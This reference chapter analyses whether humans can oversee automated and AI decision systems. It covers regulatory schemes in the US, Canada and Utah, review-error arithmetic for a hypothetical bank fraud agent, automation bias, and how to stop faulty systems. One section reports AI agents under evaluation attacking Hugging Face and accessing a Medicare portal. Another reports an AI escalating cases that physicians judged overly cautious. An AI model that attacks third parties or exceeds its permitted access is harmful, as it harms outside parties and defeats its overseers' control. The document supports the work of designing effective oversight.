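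Software that fails any of the criteria remains a device and may still be permitted, but the FDA may ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency used this route in April 2018 to permit the sale of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then decides, without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs, whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or advise another test in 12 months.

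IDx-DR analyses images, so it could not have used the exemption, however well its results were explained. Its developer had to run a trial. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system was tested on 900 patients at ten sites and its results compared with a specialist centre's grading of retinal images. To meet thresholds set in advance, the system had to detect more than 85% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

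Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the system misses 13 of them and wrongly refers about 84 healthy patients. A specialist discovers the wrong referrals on examining the patients, but the clinic may not learn about the 13 missed cases until the next test a year later. The fraud-hold agent has a similar problem, since the bank discovers some kinds of error much sooner than others. For retinopathy, the delay may be tolerable because the disease usually advances slowly and the annual test gives the clinic a second chance to detect it. Still, the system's measured performance persuaded the FDA, which did not require anyone to show that a person in the clinic could catch its mistakes.

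Oddly, a developer who relies on clinicians' review has to make that review possible but need not prove that it works, while a developer who does without the review has to prove that the system performs well.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how closely people must be involved in automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete this impact assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with little effect that people can easily reverse to Level IV for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

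In the version that applied in 2024, a system at Level I or II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people had to step in at specified points and make the final decision. A Level III system also needed approval from the deputy head, normally the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or any other person the deputy head named, was accountable for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), drafted that November, narrowed "any other person" to "senior official".

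Moving the decision up to more senior people helps because they have less to gain from approving the system. The manager who wants to clear a backlog of benefit claims has a strong interest in approving it, like the head of payments at the bank. A deputy head gains less from clearing that backlog and has more to lose from a scandal. But a senior official is unlikely to know whether the claims officers can spot a bad recommendation unless someone has measured this and put the result in the file.

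A department's answers to the questionnaire can therefore determine whether a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk. The risk answers produce a percentage score, and each level covers a quarter of the scale. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. For example, if a system that helps to end disability benefits scores 55%, it falls in Level III, but the deduction brings it below 50% and into Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some mitigation steps may well justify that change, but others, such as consulting more colleagues during the design, don't help anyone notice a wrong decision once the system is in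 use.

Missing knowledge can have the same effect. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructed departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they didn't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on a risk question it lowers the impact level, so a department that understands its system poorly could face lighter requirements.

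Canada is stricter than the United States on one point. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision. In the United States, a developer can fall outside device regulation by making it possible for a clinician to conduct an independent review.

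The directive binds federal departments, not private companies, and the Treasury Board can take measures against a department that ignores it. However, the directive only loosely specifies the final human decision it requires. An officer who gets through 120 benefit files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If she confirms every recommendation without opening the file, the department can still truthfully report that a person made all 120 decisions.

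### Utah's prescription trial

Utah allows supervision to be reduced in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for an initial period of up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use its AI system to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. Despite its title, this is the final text, which the parties signed in October 2025. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to renew prescriptions this way, but that Utah waived the requirements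 and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic's AI system, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. If the answers conflict or suggest a problem, it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

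The agreement sets out how physicians review the system's work:

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The step from phase 1 to phase 2 is bigger than the table suggests, because a physician who could have stopped a wrong renewal before the patient got the pills may now find the error after the patient has been taking them for a week. In phase 3, the physician may never see it. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and a fault causes errors in ten of them, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance.

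The original threshold would also have given physicians too few cases of most drugs. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, they would have seen little more than one case per drug on average, and most cases would have involved a few common medicines. The system could have qualified to act independently by renewing blood-pressure tablets, then renewed a drug that no physician had seen it handle. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The office also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

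Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set one in a later agreement with the company Legion Health, which requires an agreement rate above 98% over the first 250 requests and above 99% over the next 1,000. A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current phase. The office can also end an agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary law then applies again.

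### What the Utah results show

In May 2026, Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The system escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

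Out of 100 requests, physicians accepted about 65 renewals at once and questioned six or seven. In about two of those, neither physician endorsed the renewal. About nine other patients had to wait for a physician without good reason. If Utah held Doctronic to Legion's standard, Doctronic would fail at both 91% and 97%. The 97% figure also favors Doctronic, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either of two physicians accepts it, so a second opinion can only raise the rate.

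Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments on a small sample, using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a fainting spell, the reviewer would not have known to worry about it. The check against the prescription network helps with doses but not with symptoms. The state recognised at least part of this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would provide evidence from outside the patient's conversation with the AI.

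The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the whole arrangement. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every refill. That answers the concern about phase 1, but the board's argument applies mostly to the later phases, in which nobody reviews a refill beforehand.

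About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deceptive user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1, in which a physician can stop every error, and the state has yet to publish results from a phase in which the AI acts first. The office has since begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, and Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports further pilots in areas such as acne care.

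### Which rules test supervision in fact

The bank's two branches are useful for comparing these rules because they ran the same agent with very different teams. A rule that tests actual supervision should give different results for the two branches.

The EU's conformity assessment would not distinguish between the two branches, because the provider assesses the system once, before sale, and both would receive the same product with the same CE mark. The bank must assign capable overseers, but for most private deployers no authority checks this before the system goes into use. The American exemption would also treat the branches alike, because it depends on the software's intended use. Canada's directive would require a human decision in both branches or in neither, depending on the score. The policy scholar Ben Green has argued that such requirements can lend legitimacy to systems that people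 cannot oversee.

Of the four approaches, only Utah's could separate the branches. Each agreement covers one company and one product, and the state receives monthly figures on how that company's physicians handled real cases. If a team fell months behind with its reviews, the office could see it and refuse to let the company advance.

Even so, Utah's main measure is how often the physician and the machine agree, which mostly measures the machine. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement and qualify the company for the next phase. Doctronic's physicians evidently did not do this, since they questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. But a 98% pass mark gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who ask few questions, and the agreement rate can't show how many bad renewals those reviewers would approve.

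For Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems may also diagnose and treat a few minor conditions, an added rule requires an immediate pause after a critical failure or a severe adverse event. Physicians must then review every case again, which is possible only if the company still has enough of them. If a company grew to 5,000 prescriptions a day while reviewing one in ten, at three minutes each, it would need about three physicians working eight-hour shifts. Returning to full review would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 physicians.

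## Whether overseers notice the system's errors

A physician who reviews every renewal in Utah protects patients only if she recognises the bad ones, and the same goes for the bank's analysts. Decades of experiments suggest that people are rather poor at this. They miss rare errors and tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. They also overturn correct decisions, and when a system is right 99% of the time, overturning even a small share of its correct decisions can introduce many errors.

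### How a doubt becomes an alert

Suppose the fraud-hold agent releases a $900 payment to a recipient abroad, and an analyst opens the file. Her screen shows the payment, the agent's ruling and the customer's payments over the past year. She sees from the past payments that this customer has never sent money abroad, so she calls the customer, who knows nothing about the payment, and she blocks it. If her screen had shown only the agent's ruling and a score, she would have had nothing to compare the payment with and no reason to call.

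She also needs a reason to open that file rather than one of the other 20,000. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which a person must find the bad output. Handover is easier for the analyst because the case comes to her. But EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls it a flawed assumption that systems will pass unusual cases to people. A system may be unable to assess the limits of its competence, and even when it computes high uncertainty, it may have no mechanism for handing the case over. On the Friday of the fault, the agent scored the fraudulent payments as ordinary, so none would have reached an analyst through handover.

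Overseers can also watch hourly totals. Suppose the agent normally makes 40 releases an hour to one type of recipient, and the number varies by chance as random arrivals do, with a standard deviation of about six. The Friday fault adds 50 wrong releases an hour, raising the count to about 90, so an alert set at 60 would sound within the first hour. If the screen shows only the total for all recipients, which is normally 700 an hour with a standard deviation of 26, an extra 50 is less than two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an increase that large about once every day and a half, so analysts could reasonably ignore it.

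The bank also has to decide where to set the alert. If the 700 releases an hour fall into 17 types of recipient, with about 40 each, the bank has 408 hourly counts a day to watch. An alert set at 60 would go off by chance about five times a week. Lowering it to 50 would reveal smaller faults but also produce nearly 30 false alerts a day, which the analysts would soon learn to dismiss. Real payments vary by more than chance, since people pay rent on the first of the month and shop before Christmas, so the bank needs a separate normal level for each hour and season. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about trust, arguing that people can adjust how far they rely on a system only if someone has defined its normal performance.

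### One bad ruling or a bad system

The agent's 200 ordinary errors a day are spread across every type of recipient, so no count changes much, and only someone who reads the individual cases will find them. The Friday fault shows up in the counts but is hard to spot in individual cases. Each payment looks plausible, which is why the agent released it, and an analyst might read several without suspecting an error. If she does catch one, she may correct it without knowing that two colleagues have just corrected similar ones. The bank can detect the pattern by having analysts record a reason for each override and by setting an alert for, say, three overrides with the same reason in an hour.

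*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender. The judges' treatment of people with identical scores differed by race. Judges did not have to record their reasons, so nobody could reliably audit their decisions one at a time, and economists found the pattern only by analysing many sentences together. The fault was in how judges used the score rather than in the score itself, but a fault in a machine can escape case-by-case review for the same reason.

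The weakness of watching totals is that the fastest signals are the least certain. A rise in releases appears within the hour, but it may only mean that a popular shop has a sale. Complaints from defrauded customers are much stronger evidence, but they arrive weeks later. A bank that waits for them will therefore act late, while acting on the early rise will sometimes mean stopping an agent that is working properly.

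### When review adds more errors than it removes

It may seem safest to have a person check every ruling. Whether this helps depends on three quantities. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. For every decision reviewed, the reviewers remove e × d errors on average and add (1 − e) × f new ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

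e × d > (1 − e) × f.

For the fraud-hold agent, e is 1%. Suppose the analysts review all 20,000 rulings, catch 60% of the errors, and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct rulings. They catch 120 of the 200 errors but introduce 396 new ones by overturning some of the 19,800 correct rulings. The bank ends the day with 476 errors, more than twice the 200 it would have had without review.

Now suppose a separate check flags 1,000 suspicious rulings, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. Analysts with the same skill catch 72 errors and introduce about 18 new ones, so about 146 errors remain.

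| What the analysts review | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All 20,000 rulings | 120 | 396 | 476 |
| 1,000 rulings picked at random | 6 | 20 | 214 |
| 1,000 flagged rulings | 72 | 18 | 146 |

The random selection shows that the benefit comes from the flag, not the smaller workload. The condition means that a set of decisions is worth reviewing only if its error rate exceeds f / (d + f), which is 3.2% for these analysts. The error rate is 1% across all the agent's rulings and 12% among the flagged ones.

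Here f matters more than d. Even analysts who caught all 200 errors would make things worse by reviewing every ruling if they also overturned 2% of the correct ones. In practice, the rate may be higher than 2%. In Utah's pilot, a second physician accepted about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. If the second physician was right, the first had doubted around 6% of the good recommendations. However, the second opinion kept most of these doubts from becoming overrides.

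The bank could use second opinions in the same way. If two analysts had to agree before overturning a ruling, and their mistakes were independent, they would catch only 36% of the errors but overturn 0.04% of the correct rulings. Reviewing everything would leave about 136 errors, slightly fewer than reviewing only the flagged cases. But the same payment may well mislead both analysts, so their mistakes would not be independent and the true figure would be worse.

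A fair objection is that some errors cost more than others. If each of the 120 errors the analysts catch would have lost $400, catching them saves $48,000 a day. The 396 errors they create outweigh that saving only if they cost more than about $121 each. A legitimate payment that arrives two hours late may cost much less, in which case full review prevents losses even though it increases the number of errors. But at three minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, and at $40 an hour the wages would use up $40,000 of the saving. The committee should therefore compare financial losses as well as error counts, which requires knowing which correct rulings the analysts tend to overturn.

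Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, and a committee that compares them by accuracy alone would miss this difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's to reach 76% reliability, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. On 20,000 payments a day, a difference of that size would mean 1,920 more reviews, or about 12 more analysts at three minutes per review.

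### Why a better system can be harder to watch

The calculation so far treats d as fixed, but people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to each search three sets of cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools in a set of 200 images where half contained a tool, 16% in a set of 200 where a tenth did, and 30% in a set of 2,000 where one in a hundred did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

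A particular kind of error can be far rarer than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A trick that fraudsters use in one held payment out of 5,000 has a frequency of 0.02%, well within the range where the players did worst. The analysts would probably miss it, and the validators' sample of 1,000 payments would probably not include it.

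The laboratory figures do not transfer directly to the bank. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from habit. After pressing "nothing there" hundreds of times, people press it again before they have finished looking. An analyst who spends three minutes on a payment may be less prone to that, but professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, do show the effect. People in the tool experiment almost never reported a tool that was not there, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. Reviewers like that would easily pass the break-even test at an error rate of 1%, despite missing 30% of the errors. But a hammer is unmistakable once seen, and an odd payment may be genuine, so fraud analysts will probably raise many more false alarms.

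The rarity of errors is another reason to flag payments for review. An analyst who reads 160 randomly picked payments in a shift will encounter one or two errors, compared with about 19 if she reads 160 flagged ones. Flagged review is therefore closer to the 10% condition in the tool experiment than to the 1% condition. The table above uses the same d for random and flagged review, so it probably understates the advantage of flagging.

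A more accurate system can leave fewer errors uncaught even if overseers catch a smaller share of them. The rival agent from the start of this reference makes 100 errors a day instead of 200. If the analysts' catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, they would miss 70 of the rival's errors, compared with 80 of the original agent's. The danger is that after months when nearly every ruling was fine, the analysts will be slow to believe that the rival has suddenly gone wrong. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight is ineffective however willing the person is.

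How much of the work the machine does also matters. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a low degree, a machine might gather or summarise information, and at a high degree it might choose an action and carry it out. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29), meaning that people knew less about what was going on. However, only five of the eleven experiments that measured awareness found a loss, and two found a gain.

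The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects the action. The figures were 0.68 in normal use and −0.90 after a breakdown, though only a few of the six measured the effect of a breakdown. The fraud-hold agent would make the same change, from analysing to selecting the action, when the bank lets it rule on payments after a first stage of only scoring them. Analysts would then no longer have to form a view of every payment they handle. An analyst can go a whole shift without forming one, which makes her less ready to take over.

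Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's choice of experiments as reasonable but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. Students took part in most of the experiments, and the results after a breakdown concern total failure, which is easier to notice than an agent that keeps running and gets a few more rulings wrong. The direction of the effect seems reasonably well supported, but nobody could use a correlation of −0.34 to calculate how many minutes longer the bank's analysts would need.

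### Automation bias with current AI systems

Even an alert analyst may accept a wrong ruling she has reviewed. Researchers call it an error of commission when automation bias leads her to confirm a wrong release that the agent recommended, and an error of omission when she never looks at the recipient because the agent raised no flag.

The size of the effect varies between groups. In an experiment from April 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*, people first made an identification on their own and then received advice, some of it from an AI system, that contradicted them. Members of the general public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The experiment measured only errors of commission. It may also understate the problem for a bank, because its participants had committed to an answer before they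 saw the advice, whereas an analyst who sees the agent's ruling first has no answer of her own to defend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Many review screens also make corrections take extra work. If the analyst can confirm a ruling with one click but must fill in a form to overturn it, she has an incentive to agree because it saves her time. Making both choices take the same effort would remove that incentive, but it would slow down the easy cases.

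Experience only partly protects overseers against automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy dropped significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The same report describes a police force in Durham, England, whose officers frequently followed a program's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend, although the decision was theirs. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than the mammogram study, because officers should often agree with a program that is often right. Researchers would have to look at the cases in which the program was wrong to show that the officers were biased.

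*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI system's answers when they know that most of them are right, and it concluded that meaningful help is hard to provide. Explanations do not reliably help, because they can make people accept advice more often whether or not it is correct.

People can also override accurate outputs when they trust a system too little or themselves too much, according to research cited by Sterz and colleagues. In the break-even condition, automation bias lowers d, while excessive distrust raises f. Training that only tells the analysts to be more sceptical could therefore do harm. When they review everything, raising d from 60% to 90% would catch 60 more errors a day, but raising f from 2% to 3% would create 198 new ones.

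### Planted errors and selective review

Researchers have tried many ways of getting people to notice rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. When people were forced to wait before answering, they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help either. Filming them improved their searching in general but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

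Planting extra targets did help. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in 50 more trials with known Ts and showed the students the answer after each of these, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment, where most of the planted targets were of one kind, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that participants inspected about as many items as before but looked first at those resembling the targets planted most often.

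That explains why planting one kind of target may not help people notice another. In another experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. The 67 students whose planted targets were all of one kind got no better at finding the other. For the bank, planting old frauds among the held payments would keep the analysts alert to old frauds, but would probably do little to help them notice the new trick on Friday evening unless the planted cases resembled it.

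The bank could try planting errors without much extra work. Raising the share of bad rulings in a random pile of 1,000 from 1% to 10% would take 100 planted cases, or a tenth more work. Many countries already require a similar system at airports, which projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. A bank could likewise use planted errors to measure its analysts' performance before approval.

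The evidence for planting errors is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only remedy that raised detection in an earlier set of seven experiments, and it also raised false alarms. The extra false alarms can cancel most of the benefit. If planted errors raised d from 60% to 70% and f from 2% to 3%, the analysts would leave 142 errors in the 1,000 flagged payments instead of 146. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success with working on reviewers' motivation, but false feedback means misleading staff about their results, which a bank could hardly do for long.

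Selective review has better support, provided the system flags the right cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. For a held payment, the set might be "release", "block" or both. If it contains one answer, the system acts alone, and if it contains two, a person chooses. People who chose from such sets made more accurate decisions on certain tasks. But the guarantee holds only while new payments resemble those the bank used to set up the method, so it does not cover new kinds of fraud.

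For this reason the bank should not rely on flags alone. In the example above, 80 of the 200 errors are in the 19,000 rulings that nobody flagged. If the analysts also read 200 of those rulings each day, picked at random, they would usually find so few errors that the work would seem wasteful. They would overturn four or five rulings, most of which were correct. But if the Friday fault ran all day, the sample would contain about a dozen more errors, and the number of overrides would rise to about 12. Reading the random sample would correct few individual errors, but it would give the analysts a chance to discover that the flag has stopped working.

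### Detection delays in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long a developer can take to detect what its own agents have done. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents' part in it on 20 July, about a week after it ended. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June.

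These delays are much longer than any in the bank's example, where the badly staffed branch needed 64 hours to stop the Friday fault. At $20,000 an hour, a fault that went unnoticed for 30 days would cost $14.4 million. The comparison is limited, because a fraud analyst watches a narrow stream of similar decisions, while these agents could act in many different ways, and most of what they did was presumably harmless. Richard and colleagues regard the failures that AI developers disclosed in July as symptoms of a wider problem, which is that testing remains largely ad hoc.

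The Hugging Face case also shows that people can notice a failure without knowing its source. The victim knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the delay in detecting a failure and the errors people make in attributing it as separate things to measure. Both tend to grow when the records don't link one step to the next. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Short runs give people frequent chances to look, so a developer who lengthens them to save labour also increases how long a failure can go unseen.

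At the bank, a customer or another bank may well be the first to notice a fraud. If the complaint goes to a call centre that cannot tell which system released the payment, it may take days to reach the analysts who could stop the agent. The committee should therefore ask how long a complaint takes to reach the analysts, as well as how long they need to notice a fault on their own screens.

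## Whether overseers can act in time and at scale

Suppose an analyst has noticed the bulge in releases on Friday evening and is fairly sure that the agent is wrong. She still needs permission to stop the agent, the stop has to work, and someone has to rule on the payments that keep arriving. All of this has to happen while the bank can still prevent or undo the harm. Whether it can depends largely on how fast payments move and how many people are on duty, both of which the bank can calculate before it approves the agent.

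### Stopping the agent and carrying on without it

In the bank's first branch, analysts may suspend the agent on their own judgment. But an analyst who expects a reprimand for every needless stop will wait for more evidence while the fault costs $20,000 an hour. The committee can make the decision easier by writing down when to stop the agent, for example whenever an alert sounds and the analyst finds that two of the first five payments she opens were wrongly released.

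The stop also has to cover payments that the agent has approved but that have not been sent. If the agent passes its rulings to another program that sends payments every 15 minutes, switching off the agent may leave a full batch waiting to be sent. On the Friday of the fault, that batch would contain about 12 wrong releases. A kill function like the one that EU rules require for trading algorithms would cancel the waiting payments.

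Once the agent is off, the fallback has to do its work. The bank holds about 833 payments an hour. If an analyst spent four minutes on each, a minute more than in the earlier examples so that she could also record her reasons, the bank would need 56 analysts working at once to keep up. If it left the payments on hold from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., 10,000 of them would be waiting in the morning, and some customers would have missed a rent payment.

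Suspending the agent for only one type of recipient is much easier to staff than switching it off entirely. People then have to decide on about 100 payments an hour, including the fraudulent ones, which seven analysts can do. If the analyst can only switch off the whole agent, she has to weigh a loss of $20,000 an hour against thousands of delayed payments, and she may reasonably hesitate.

### How long the window stays open

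The intervention window is the time in which people can still prevent a failure's harm. If a system wrongly releases a fraudulent payment, the window closes when the fraudster withdraws the money or the bank loses its right to recall it. If a fault causes 50 such releases an hour, each payment has its own window, so people who intervene late may still save the most recent ones.

Suppose the bank can recall a payment for a fixed period after release, and that every recall within that period succeeds. The losses from the Friday fault in the two branches would then be as follows:

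| Recall period | First branch, stopping after 2 hours | Second branch, stopping after 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $1.28 million |
| 1 hour | $20,000 | $1.26 million |
| 2 hours | $0 | $1.24 million |
| 24 hours | $0 | $800,000 |
| 3 days | $0 | $0 |

A bank can therefore make a system easier to supervise by employing staff who respond faster or by allowing more time to recall payments. A one-hour recall period halves the loss for the quick team but hardly helps the slow one. A three-day period would give even the analyst who works office hours enough time to act, but recipients would object to waiting that long before they could rely on a payment.

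Few developers say publicly how anyone could intervene in the time available. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reports an audit of 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, checkpoint placement in six and a means of recovery in two. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, and developers may have controls they do not publish. Still, the audit suggests that developers describe how to record an agent's actions far more often than how to undo them.

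The window can also shrink when a bank adds more automation. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate work to other agents, activity speeds up and less time passes between a failure and its consequences. Suppose a second agent at the bank credited the recipient as soon as the fraud-hold agent released a payment. The analysts might then lose an hour they had relied on, even though nobody had changed the fraud-hold agent.

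### Knight Capital's 97 emails

A long window for intervention helps only if someone uses it, as the American broker Knight Capital discovered in 2012. Knight used an automatic router to split customers' share orders and send the pieces to exchanges. The router followed hand-written rules and was not a learned system, but the case is still useful because the firm's arrangements for noticing and stopping a fault failed along with the code.

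The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers in Knight's router. That server still held an old function that could no longer detect when an order was filled. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

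The first detectable sign of the problem came almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade. In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the unintended positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account after the opening. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped the router automatically when it passed the limit. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to find the problem while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those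 servers began to send bad orders too.

The technicians understandably wanted to repair the router, since disconnecting it would have cut off customers. But at $10 million a minute, even a five-minute diagnosis cost $50 million. The bank would lose money far more slowly, but analysts who have spent two hours noticing the Friday fault have only one hour left before losses reach the committee's $60,000 limit. A sensible rule would have them suspend the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

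### Events that nobody can block

Knight could have disconnected its router at any moment, but it could not take back completed trades. In the 1980s, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out a general condition that shows why this difference matters. They studied a controller that follows a sequence of events in a machine and can block only some of them, which the theory calls controllable. Their field calls this controller a "supervisor", although it is logic, not a person.

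Su (2016), in *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?*, gives the example of a water tank with a valve at the bottom. The controller can open or close the valve and measure the water level, but it cannot directly stop the water from rising. To keep the tank from ever becoming dangerously full, the controller must use the valve early enough, because once the water is about to reach the top, there is no event left for it to block.

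The condition says that no event the controller cannot block may lead from permitted to forbidden behaviour. Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the machine can produce, and K the set of permitted sequences, including their beginnings. Let U be the set of events that the controller cannot block. Then K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every event u in U,

if su is in L, then su is in K,

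where su means the sequence s followed by u. In compact form, KU ∩ L ⊆ K.

Suppose a bank cannot recall a fraudulent payment after releasing it. The bank wants to permit the sequence "hold, release" and forbid "hold, release, withdrawal", but it cannot prevent the withdrawal. The condition therefore fails, however closely the bank monitors the payment after release. The bank must either forbid the release or change the system so that it can block a later event. For example, it could wait a day after the release before the money leaves, which would give an analyst a chance to stop the money from leaving.

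The bank also has to know which payments to block. Su requires a controller to respond the same way to any two sequences it cannot tell apart. If a fraudulent payment looks exactly like a genuine one at the moment of release, the bank must release both or block both. To guarantee that no fraudulent payment ever leaves, the bank would have to block every genuine payment that looks the same as a fraudulent one, which no bank would accept.

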